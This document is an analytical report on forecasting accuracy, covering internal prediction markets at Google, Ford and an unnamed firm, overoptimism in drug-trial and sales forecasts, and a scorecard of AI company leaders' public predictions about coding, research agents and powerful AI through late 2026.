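### Crowds against official forecasters

The three companies ran their markets quite differently. The details come from Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft of *Corporate Prediction Markets*.

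| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could bet | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 chosen employees |
| People who bet | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news and "fun" questions | Weekly sales and proposed car features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
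| Reward | Raffle prizes worth $10,000 a quarter | A lottery for several $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |

For 13 weeks, Ford's official forecaster and the prediction market both predicted weekly sales of six models. The market's average squared error was 25% lower than the forecaster's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.104). A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two were equally accurate. The best combination of the two forecasts gave the forecaster's roughly half as much weight as the market's, so he also knew something that the traders didn't. Few of the traders could see his figures.

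Google's comparison is more relevant to project insiders. For a question such as how many new users Gmail would have, the organisers asked the product's manager to divide the range of answers into five equally likely parts. The middle of the third part is roughly the manager's forecast. In the draft's figures, market prices from the first day of trading had a squared error 27% lower than the managers' forecasts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

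However, the managers were at some disadvantage. They may have set the ranges in a few minutes as a favour, and the traders saw those ranges before they bet. The comparison therefore shows that colleagues could improve on a project insider's forecast, but not that they could have forecast as well without seeing it.

Evidence from other companies is thinner. Hewlett-Packard and Intel tried using prediction markets to forecast sales, and Siemens tried using them to forecast whether projects would meet deadlines. Cowgill and colleagues called the early results from Hewlett-Packard and Siemens encouraging. Keyrock's *Prediction Markets* (2026) claims that Hewlett-Packard's market beat the official forecasts 75% of the time, but Keyrock is a trading firm with an interest in such markets. Most of these experiments were much smaller than the three that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, so the 75% might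 represent only a few wins.

### Too much hope about deadlines

Google's traders were too optimistic. On questions with two possible answers, the one better for Google traded at an average of 46%, according to Cowgill and colleagues. People who bought it lost 26 points on average, so it came true only about 20% of the time, with heavily traded questions given more weight.

The error depended on the subject. By the 2013 draft's estimates, traders overpriced good outcomes by about 24 points when the question was whether a project would finish on schedule. On demand for Google's products, they overpriced them by about 4 points, which could have been chance. On outside news, they underpriced them by about 11 points. The traders were most optimistic about what Google's staff controlled, which they should also have known the most about.

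The bias grew as people traded on a question, from close to zero in the first few trades to 12 to 16 points after the fiftieth. Some of this increase may be due to the kind of question that attracted so many trades, but the traders had presumably also learned more by then, and that didn't make them less hopeful.

Ford's employees made a similar mistake about proposed car features. They bet on whether a focus group would show enough interest in each feature at a given price, and they overestimated the chances of features that had only lukewarm support among the staff. Apparently none of those features attracted the required interest, though the market was accurate enough about the most popular ones. Ford later said it had decided against a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of the trading. The researchers could study only the first two weeks or so of these bets, so nobody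 knows whether the traders would have learned.

Firm X's traders showed almost no bias. They bet on outside events, such as the unemployment rate or the price of spandex in China, and had no project to defend. They were also a small, carefully chosen group, which may explain some of the difference. Unbiased forecasts can still be poor, as the finance chiefs' stock market forecasts showed. Firm X's market did better than the finance chiefs, but its squared error was only 8% to 9% lower than that of the experts who had set up the questions.

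### Project insiders and their colleagues

Cowgill and Zitzewitz used Google's project records to identify project insiders, and a company survey to identify their friends. Insiders and their friends together made about 10% of the trades, and they leaned optimistic. Experienced software engineers at headquarters, whom the researchers expected to be well informed about the company generally, were less optimistic than other traders and made more profit.

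In the introduction to their draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz write that project insiders' trades were neither systematically profitable nor unprofitable, but later they write that insiders earned lower returns. Their estimates support the introduction. Project insiders did 1.3 points worse per ticket than other traders, with a standard error of 4.6 points, so the true difference could easily be several points in either direction. The insiders' friends did 2.7 points worse, which could also be due to chance. Engineers did 8.8 points better, which is probably not due to chance.

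These estimates complicate the contrast slightly. The lower optimism came mainly from people who worked at headquarters or had been at Google longer, while the higher profits came mainly from engineers. The estimate of insiders' own optimism was also imprecise, and only their friends' optimism was statistically clear. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2015) reports that the published paper still attributes Google's bias partly to people who were too optimistic about their own and their friends' projects.

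Working on a project gave people no measurable advantage in betting on it, though they may still have known useful things. Someone who keeps buying overpriced tickets should lose money, so if the insiders really broke even, their knowledge may have made up for their optimism. The estimate is too imprecise to tell whether they did break even. An outsider who could ask only one person about a company's deadline would probably do better to ask an experienced engineer from another team, provided that engineer could see the project's data.

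Some finance professors would expect project insiders to forecast much better than anyone else. "Nobody is more informed than insiders," according to Tippie College of Business (2026). The article quotes Tom Rietz, a board member of the Iowa Electronic Market, on which Google modeled its own market. He argues that anyone who wants a market to contain as much information as possible should want insiders to trade in it.

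Insiders have an enormous advantage when the company already holds the answer. In May 2026 American authorities charged a Google software engineer over bets on the company's 2025 "Year in Search" rankings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026) reports the allegation that he looked up the expected rankings with internal tools and bet on more than 20 contracts before Google published the results. If the charges are true, he had little need to forecast. A programmer who bets that his team will finish by September can't look up the answer, because it depends on work that nobody has done yet.

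The same caution applies to other suspected insider bets on public markets. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, discusses trades connected with a strike on Iran that seem to have relied on non-public information. Someone who knows that a government has ordered a strike is much closer to knowing the outcome than someone who knows only how a project is progressing.

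### Overconfidence, office politics and targets

Google's traders may have traded too optimistically because they sincerely overrated their teams or because they wanted to impress their managers. The company displayed the market's prices on its internal home page, and the prizes came to only about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. An employee could therefore make his project look healthier without giving up much prize money.

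That would explain why the bias was largest for deadlines. But project insiders and their friends made only a tenth of the trades, so they could not easily have moved prices so far on their own. The effect of the share price is also hard to explain as office politics. When Google's shares rose by 2%, a fairly ordinary daily move, traders priced good outcomes 3 to 4 points higher than usual, and the effect was gone within two days. A rise in the share price gives employees no new reason to flatter their managers about deadlines. The effect probably doesn't reflect real news about the projects either, because such news should have had a lasting effect on prices. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think it reflects the mood of the whole company.

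A third possibility is that some people mistook targets for forecasts. Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, so someone who bet that every goal would be met would lose money. New employees tended to be optimistic, especially about deadlines and demand. Most had come straight from university and may not yet have learned how Google set its goals.

This can't be the whole explanation either. Traders gave the better outcome an average chance of 46%, well below 65%. Not every such question was about a company goal, but the traders as a group evidently knew that many goals would fail. They still expected too few failures, much as Kahneman and Tversky's planners allow too little time for delays.

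Google's bias faded over the two and a half years and had disappeared by the end of the sample, according to the published introduction quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). This also counts against office politics as an explanation, because employees presumably wanted to impress their managers as much in 2007 as in 2005. Experienced traders had started to bet against optimistic traders and earned higher returns. Traders who did badly were more likely to stop trading. In the draft, only 36% of those who traded in one quarter traded again in the next.

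So part of the improvement came from a change in who was forecasting. A company that only asks each project's staff for a date doesn't get this benefit, because the same people answer every time and nobody profits from correcting them.

A company that polls many employees may also get fewer independent opinions than it thinks. Cowgill and colleagues found that people who shared an office made the most similar bets, and that bets were less similar the farther apart people sat on the same floor. Bets by people on different floors were no more similar than bets by people in different cities. Google moved its American staff about every 90 days, and the researchers used these moves to rule out the possibility that like-minded employees had chosen to sit together. If ten people in one corner of a building all expect a launch in June, an outsider shouldn't count that as ten separate forecasts.

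### Managers who didn't want the answer

An accurate forecast that a project is failing can help to save it. For six quarters in a row, Google aimed to fill a particular senior executive position, and the traders kept giving it poor odds. Another executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the position that quarter.

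Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four cases, at different companies, in which senior managers had an internal prediction market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they couldn't name, became a well-known disaster. They suggest that the managers may already have known about the problems and not wanted the rest of the staff to find out.

These cases mean that the surviving records may make prediction markets look more accurate than they are. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* points out that a market that forecasts badly is unlikely to last long enough to be studied, and that only three companies shared their data. Cowgill had also helped create Google's market. Google left out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because forecasts of them would have been inside information. The results may therefore not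 hold for the projects a company guards most closely.

Google's and Ford's markets had both closed by the time the paper came out. Google's shut down in 2011, for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Schwarz reports that its founders hoped to turn it into a public product, but American gambling law prevented them.

Schwarz tried to start a market at Waymo before he revived Google's. He built a prototype in which engineers forecast how projects would change his team's measures of safety, and showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice-president agreed that the forecasts would help different divisions understand the safety figures, but said his own division was trying to restrict that sort of information. Waymo had become more secretive since its lawsuit against Uber. Schwarz wonders whether a manager would have stepped in early if the whole company had been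 able to bet on whether the team would meet Larry Page's 2015 challenge, which it missed by years.

Schwarz returned to Google and launched its second prediction market in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed a bet, roughly ten times as many as in the first market. Schwarz found that traders were again optimistic and again bet similarly to their neighbours, but he doesn't say how large either effect was. The first market's traders had lost their bias by 2007, but they apparently didn't pass on what they had learned to later employees.

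Even managers who accepted that the market was accurate didn't always want it. Google forecasts how much computing equipment, power and land its data centres will need, and an error can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers responsible for these forecasts agreed that the market would improve them, but they cared more about keeping the existing process transparent and easy to adjust. Hundreds of people used that process, partly to decide which parts of Google would get scarce equipment.

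In 2022 Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language-model research set up a contest to forecast the technology. Employees bet on technical milestones, such as the size of the company's next model, and on product launches, such as whether Gmail would have a language model by the spring of 2023. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's top executives rushed to respond. Most of the employees who worked on language models, or had used Google's own models, were much less surprised.

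Schwarz concluded that he should have asked about rivals instead of his own company, because executives would have wanted to know when Microsoft would put a language model into Outlook, or how large OpenAI's next model would be. He argues that forecasts about rivals are also much easier to introduce, because they don't embarrass a team within the company or reveal its project's secrets.

That makes them easier for managers to accept, but not necessarily more accurate. Google's engineers would have been forecasting OpenAI's plans without OpenAI's data, just as General Groves lacked Soviet data when he predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. But they would have had no project of their own to defend, and Google's earlier traders weren't too optimistic about news from outside the company. A contest with questions about both companies could have shown whether having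 private data mattered more than having no project to defend.

In 2024 an Anthropic employee announced that the company had started an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". If Anthropic published the prices, outsiders could compare what its staff expect with the dates its executives give in public.

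## Whether a long record of results corrects drug companies' optimism

Google's traders lost their optimism within two and a half years, probably partly because they learned fairly quickly whether their bets had paid off. Drug companies wait much longer for results, but they have tested thousands of drugs, and anyone can look up how many failed. The companies have learned from this record how often drugs fail on average. But the people who run individual trials are still far too hopeful, especially about their schedules, and forecasts of new drugs' sales are often wildly wrong.

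### The odds for a new drug

Companies test drugs on people in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on a larger group. The company then asks a regulator for approval. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, found that from 2014 to 2023, 47.3% of drugs passed Phase I, 28.0% passed Phase II, 55.0% passed Phase III and 91.8% passed the regulator's review. A new drug's chance of passing all four stages was therefore:

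0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 6.7%

Chancellor's data count each disease separately, so a drug that a company tests against three diseases appears three times. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts each drug once. For 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, it found an average success rate from Phase I to a first approval of 14.3%, with company rates ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. A forecast of whether a drug will ever reach the market should start nearer this higher average, and a forecast for a particular disease should start nearer Chancellor's lower one.

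The rate has also been falling. Earlier editions of Chancellor's data gave 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. A company that relied on the 2014 figure would expect about ten approvals from 100 programmes and get about seven. Chancellor thinks companies now look for signs of benefit as early as Phase I and drop weak drugs sooner. That would explain the lower pass rate in Phase I, but the remaining drugs should then have done better in later phases, and they did worse. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that the industry's success rates were unchanged in the latest year.

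The drug industry already knows its failure rates. *Need for NAMs*, a review of drug failures, collected published rates for drugs that entered Phase I from 1963 onwards. Drug companies can therefore base forecasts on the results of similar past projects much more easily than the builders of a fusion reactor can.

### Companies' own probabilities

According to *Predicting drug approvals*, which describes a forecasting challenge at Novartis, drug developers typically start from the historical approval rate for the same kind of drug at the same phase. They then discuss the particular project's risks, without a set structure, and adjust the rate. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the same order, but they also wanted forecasters to limit the adjustment according to how well that kind of evidence had predicted results, and unstructured discussions don't impose this limit.

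GSK used to make the more basic mistake of treating a trial's statistical power as its probability of success, according to *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials*. Power is the chance that a trial will give a statistically significant result if the drug works as well as the designers assumed. GSK designed its Phase III trials to have 90% power, but far fewer than 90% of the industry's trials succeeded, which helped GSK notice the mistake.

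Suppose there is a 60% chance that a drug works as well as assumed and a 40% chance that it does nothing, in which case the trial still has a 2.5% chance of a false positive. The chance of success is then:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 55%

Livermore's 85% chance of ignition had the same weakness. GSK now asks experts how well the drug might work and simulates the trial across the range of their answers. This removes the mistake about power, but the result will still be too high if the experts are too hopeful.

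Companies rarely publish the probabilities of success they gave their drugs, so outsiders can seldom check them against the results. The closest direct test uses forecasts by the doctors and scientists who run trials, most of whom work outside the industry.

### Trial leaders

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each respondent gave the probability that their trial would show a significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish collecting its main data by the registered date.

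The last column of the table shows the score for someone who ignored the leaders and gave every trial the average success rate of other trials.

| Event | Trials with known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Leaders' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
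| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

Always answering 50%, which takes no knowledge of the trials, would have scored 0.25. The trial leaders only matched that score when forecasting results, and did much worse on recruitment and dates. More than half the leaders were at least 90% sure of recruiting everyone they needed.

The base rate for finishing on time was itself too high. Benjamin and colleagues calculated it from other trials that had already reported an actual completion date, 27.3% of which had finished on time. This left out trials that were still running, many of which were presumably late.

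The leaders did know something about their results. If we pick one trial that succeeded and one that didn't, there is about a 76% chance that the leader of the successful one had given the higher probability. For finishing on time, the chance was only 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. By Kahneman and Tversky's rough rule (double the proportion and subtract 1), *r* is about 0.52 for results and 0.10 for dates. We can use this to correct a leader who is 90% sure of both:

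result: 43.3 + 0.52 × (90 − 43.3) ≈ 68%

date: 13.4 + 0.10 × (90 − 13.4) ≈ 21%

So an outsider should take the leader's confidence about the drug fairly seriously but almost ignore his confidence about the schedule. Leaders may have had results from earlier trials to judge the drug by, but nothing comparable for predicting how quickly hospitals would find patients.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of drug companies. Only one in six leaders replied, and companies were the sole sponsors of just 46 of the 536 trials in the last row. Companies employ people to plan recruitment, so they may do better than other sponsors. A trial that finished even a day late also counted as late, so the figures don't give a slip factor.

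Recruitment is slow in the industry's trials too. The median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). We can't tell from this figure how long the companies had forecast enrolment would take. But enrolment was getting slower, so even a planner who relied on the record of earlier trials would have tended to finish late.

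### Sales forecasts

Most published evidence on sales forecasts covers outside analysts rather than the companies' own staff. The best-known study is by Cha, Rifai and Sarraf of the consultancy McKinsey, who examined 1,700 analyst forecasts for 260 drugs launched from 2002 to 2011. Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts* reports that more than 60% of the forecasts were over 40% too high or too low. Forecasts of peak sales were off by 71% a year before launch, 58% at launch, and 45% six years after launch.

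Six years of sales data reduced the error in analysts' forecasts by less than a quarter from its level at launch. Analysts were also no more accurate about drugs that followed a similar one onto the market, although they could see how the first had sold. They tended to underestimate sales of cancer drugs, perhaps because doctors later found more uses for them, and to overestimate sales of heart and brain drugs.

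Studies disagree about how often new drugs' first-year sales fall short of forecasts. McKinsey's *The secret of successful drug launches* (2014) found that two thirds of 210 drugs launched between 2003 and 2009 sold less than analysts had expected. Deloitte's *Successful drug launch strategy* put the share at 36% for drugs approved in the United States between 2012 and 2017. Analysts' forecasts may have improved, but the two firms may also have defined a miss differently.

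Analysts' forecasts partly reflect companies' private views. The consultancy L.E.K. notes that those made just before a launch draw heavily on what the company's managers expect. Even so, 40% of the products fell short of those forecasts, according to the Journal for Clinical Studies.

The evidence about the companies' own forecasts is much weaker. Levin (2009), an executive at a forecasting firm, wrote that over 17 years the industry's forecasts of first-year prescriptions had come within 30% of the actual number only about 15% of the time. He was selling a better method, and gave no data that outsiders could check. Shaywitz (2023), in *Sterile Information*, cited a Boston Consulting Group study that found essentially no correlation between the peak sales predicted when a drug was approved and its later sales. He used this to criticise Novartis, which had just decided to forecast sales before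 a drug entered human trials.

### Why the record doesn't teach forecasters more

A drug takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, as Schuhmacher and colleagues note, and its sales may peak long after that. *How accurate are long term sales forecasts?* (2017), by the consultancy groupH, points out that even when a drug is in late trials, its peak sales may be more than ten years away. By then the forecasters have often changed jobs and nobody can find the data they used, so the company never checks the forecast. groupH reviewed 50 of its own projects from as early as 2003, which seems to be unusual.

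Forecasters may also have little reason to find out whether they are too optimistic. A team whose drug moves on to the next phase keeps its budget and its jobs, and if the drug fails years later, people will blame biology. According to Shaywitz, Eli Lilly's research chief, Daniel Skovronsky, concluded that the company had been advancing marginal drugs because they met a commercial need, and that these drugs later failed.

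A small company with a single drug has even more reason to continue. Suppose it has $50 million left, enough for a trial with a 10% chance of earning $400 million. The trial is worth $40 million on average, so the shareholders would do better to take their money back. But the staff would then lose their jobs. They could keep them just by persuading the board that the chance is 13%, which would make the trial worth $52 million. They wouldn't have to lie, because nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 13% chance by looking at one drug.

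Even a company without such incentives would be too optimistic about the drugs it chose, because picking the drugs with the highest forecasts favors those it has overestimated. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product development optimizer's curse* roughly estimates that this makes companies overvalue the drugs they send into Phase III by 25% to 45% on average. A company could correct for this by lowering its forecast for every drug it chooses, but it would have to keep its old forecasts to know by how much.

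The feedback is also one-sided, because a company eventually finds out that it advanced a bad drug but rarely finds out that it dropped a good one.

### AstraZeneca's five questions

AstraZeneca reviewed its past projects, including its failures, and drew up five things to get right before spending heavily on a drug. *Recent Progress in European Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products and Beyond* lists them as the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. The company reported that its success rate then rose from 4% to 19%, according to *Six decades of evidence*.

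It is hard to say how much of this rise came from choosing projects better because, as *Six decades of evidence* notes, AstraZeneca also changed how it checked targets, modelled doses, selected patients and assessed safety.

Luck may have helped too, because companies tend to reform after a bad run. Suppose a company's true success rate is 10% and it tests 50 drugs. It has about an 11% chance of two successes or fewer, a rate of 4% or less. Among 18 such companies, about two should have a run that bad through luck alone, and most of them would do better the next time without changing anything. But a rise to 19% would be unusual, because the company would have only about a 6% chance of nine or more successes from its next 50 drugs.

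Schuhmacher and colleagues' figures allow a rough outside check. AstraZeneca had 17 approvals from 129 drugs, or 13.2%, which ranks it 12th of the 18 companies. Because the period began in 2006 and includes years before and after the reform, the average result is consistent with a real improvement. But it suggests that AstraZeneca was catching up with its rivals rather than overtaking them.

Other companies have reported similar gains. Pfizer's Phase II success rate rose from 19% to 53% after it made more use of biomarkers (measurements that show whether a drug is acting on the body as intended), according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*. More recently, Roland reports that small companies that used AI to find or design their drugs had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above similar companies that didn't. In Phase II they did no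 better than the others, and there were only a few such drugs. By Chancellor's figures, more than 75% of drugs across the industry passed Phase I in 2006–08, and most of those still failed later.

AstraZeneca could tell from the base rate that most of its drugs would fail, but not which ones. Its private files showed what had gone wrong in each project, including those that outsiders had barely heard of, and the company used them to decide which drugs to stop.

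However, AstraZeneca's higher success rate doesn't show that its forecasts became better calibrated, or even that it found more drugs. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates would work, and that a company's review approves 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The company will test 7 good drugs and 27 bad ones, so its success rate will rise from 10% to about 21%. It will avoid 63 failures, which may save a lot of money, but it will also reject 3 drugs that would have worked. A company can raise its success rate even more easily by copying existing drugs, and Chancellor warns that if every programme were designed to succeed, the industry would produce only copies.

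Merck nearly gave up a successful cancer drug, pembrolizumab, which it now sells as Keytruda. Its researchers kept the drug in development while successive managers tried to stop it. According to Shaywitz, Merck was within days of licensing it to another company.

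## What AI company insiders forecast and what happened

Some AI company insiders have made forecasts for dates only months away, while drug companies may wait ten years to learn whether a forecast was right. Most of these AI forecasts were about the companies' own work, and the company that made the forecast usually decided whether it had come true.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, and how accurate his forecast was depends mainly on whose code is counted.

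If he meant everyone's code, he was far too early. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The study appeared about four months after the later of Amodei's two dates, though its data were presumably older. Google has since put its own share at 75%.

Amodei's forecast was much closer for Anthropic. A spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share at over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, and Amodei claimed as early as October 2025 that his forecast had come true there.

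The figures differ partly because the leaders included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code that staff merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative. Its records miss some of Claude's work, and people didn't type all of the remaining lines.

If Amodei's claim in October counts, his forecast took about seven months to come true, which is a slip factor of 1.2 from his later date and 2.3 from his earlier one. If AI has to write 90% of merged code, Anthropic was probably still short after 14 months, so the slip factor is at least 2.3 even from the later date.

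Amodei still deserves a good deal of credit. Until Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the merged code. An outsider with that figure would hardly have expected Claude to write 80% by May 2026. But Amodei also ran the company, so he could encourage his staff to use the tool, much as NASA could spend more to reach the Moon on time.

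Having AI write 90% of the code also speeds up engineers less than it might seem, because coding is only part of their work. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code, and AI now does 90% of that instantly. She still has 64% of her old work to do, so she is about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.64). Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

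In the same talk, Amodei said Anthropic might reach level 3 of its model safety levels that year. Level 3 is for models that could, for example, help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. He had an unusually good basis for this forecast, because Anthropic's tests already showed its latest model getting close. The forecast came true early, in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to a new model as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

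### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company met the first target "according to our measurements". The slip factor for that target is about 0.9.

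OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet its researchers had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if the agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for instance, they did fewer than 35% of them without help.

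This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since the definition allows human direction and human interns need help too. But OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. It also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and it calls its measurements preliminary.

OpenAI also reports that its research staff use 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as a day it spends on a discovery.

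The 2028 target will be harder to judge. Harvey describes a system that could handle entire research projects autonomously, while OpenAI now describes one that works under human supervision. A single system might fit both descriptions, but before March 2028 someone should decide what would count. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, so they have done little of the work that separates a lead researcher from an intern.

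### Agents at work and AI smarter than anyone

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. He said only that this "may" happen, so no outcome could have proved him wrong, but it arguably did happen at Anthropic. The amount of code each engineer merged there had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it.

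In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His access to Meta's private data evidently hadn't prevented him from overestimating how fast they would advance.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" the next year. There is no agreed test for this. If it means that AI can do any intellectual job as well as the best person, it had not happened by the end of 2025. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AIs capable of all remote work had still not arrived, and might or might not within a year. On that reading, Musk's slip factor is at least 1.5.

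### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's best-known forecast date comes from its March 2025 advice to the White House. On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also stated without hedging that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

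In his talk that month, Amodei said he was 70% or 80% confident that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or maybe four years. If powerful AI arrived in mid-2028, the date on the website would be wrong, the date in the submission would be consistent with it, and Amodei's forecast would be right. The talk is probably the best source for outsiders who want Anthropic's real forecast, because it is the only version with a probability.

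Anthropic defined the powerful AI system it was forecasting as one that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use any digital tool that a person working at a computer can use. The system would reason through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and it could control laboratory equipment and robots.

By the end of November 2026, AI had met parts of this definition. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. If the proof stands, it is Nobel-level work, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. But the definition requires excellence in most disciplines, and Zvi says that AIs are still remarkably bad at writing.

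METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In spring 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic expected that in 2026 AI would become able to do tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

That forecast extends a trend. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, and an Anthropic model had reached 12 hours by about March 2026. Nine more months at that rate would give:

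12 × 2^(9/4) ≈ 57 hours

This is about seven working days, so the forecast was reasonable if the trend held. But Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, so the forecast might come true without anyone being able to show it.

Amodei seems to have moved his forecast for powerful AI back a little. In 2026 he predicted that what he calls "a country of geniuses" was another year or two away, which puts it in 2027 or 2028.

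Anthropic also deliberately postponed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Six weeks is about 6% of the 25 months between the White House submission and the end of March 2027. If Anthropic misses its forecast date by a year, the postponement will explain little of the delay.

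The table scores the claims to early December 2026.

| Claim | Due | Outcome | Who judged | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Not if it means any intellectual job | No agreed judge | At least 1.5 |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Arguably true at Anthropic | No agreed judge | None, because of "may" |
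| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Anthropic's leaders say 90% or more, but its merged code was over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic | 1.2 to 2.3 by the leaders' figure, probably at least 2.3 by merged code |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic | At least 1.2 |
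| Amodei, March 2025: safety level 3 may come "this year" | End of 2025 | Anthropic applied the safeguards in May 2025 | Anthropic | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | About March 2027 | Partly met | No agreed judge | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern | September 2026 | Declared met on 6 September | OpenAI | 0.9 |
| OpenAI, October 2025: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "Strong progress" | OpenAI | Not yet due |
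| Anthropic, mid-2026: tasks that take a person days "could come into range" | End of 2026 | At least 16 hours in spring 2026 | METR | Can't be measured yet |

### Time and distance from the laboratory

The insiders' most accurate forecasts looked less than a year ahead. But these were also about things their own companies measured, so it is hard to tell whether the short horizon or the good data made them more accurate.

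Two of Amodei's forecasts help to separate them. The 90% forecast had the same horizon whether it referred to Anthropic's code or everyone's, but it was much closer to the truth for Anthropic's. The other forecast dates from about 2019, when he worked at OpenAI. In his talk he recalled that models then cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train. He and his colleagues forecast that models would keep improving with more data and computing power even when they cost $100 million or more.

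That is at least a 10,000-fold increase over several years, and the trend held. A long-range forecast about something the researchers measured directly succeeded, while a six-month forecast about other people's workplaces failed. However, Amodei was recalling his success years later and had less reason to bring up forecasts that failed. These few cases only hint that accuracy depends more on how closely a forecast relates to the lab's own measurements than on how far ahead it is made.

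The shortest-range forecasts cover only the next few days. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a public prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total. The Information reported suspicions that people with private information were behind such bets.

This is weak evidence. Some accounts will win whatever happens, and people investigate the winners. The four accounts also bet on the same event, so their wins count as only one correct forecast. If the release had an even chance of happening in time, four people guessing "yes" would have had a 50% chance of all winning.

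If they were insiders, they had an edge of a few days and may simply have seen the release schedule, much as the Google engineer is accused of looking up the search rankings.

### Outsiders and near-insiders

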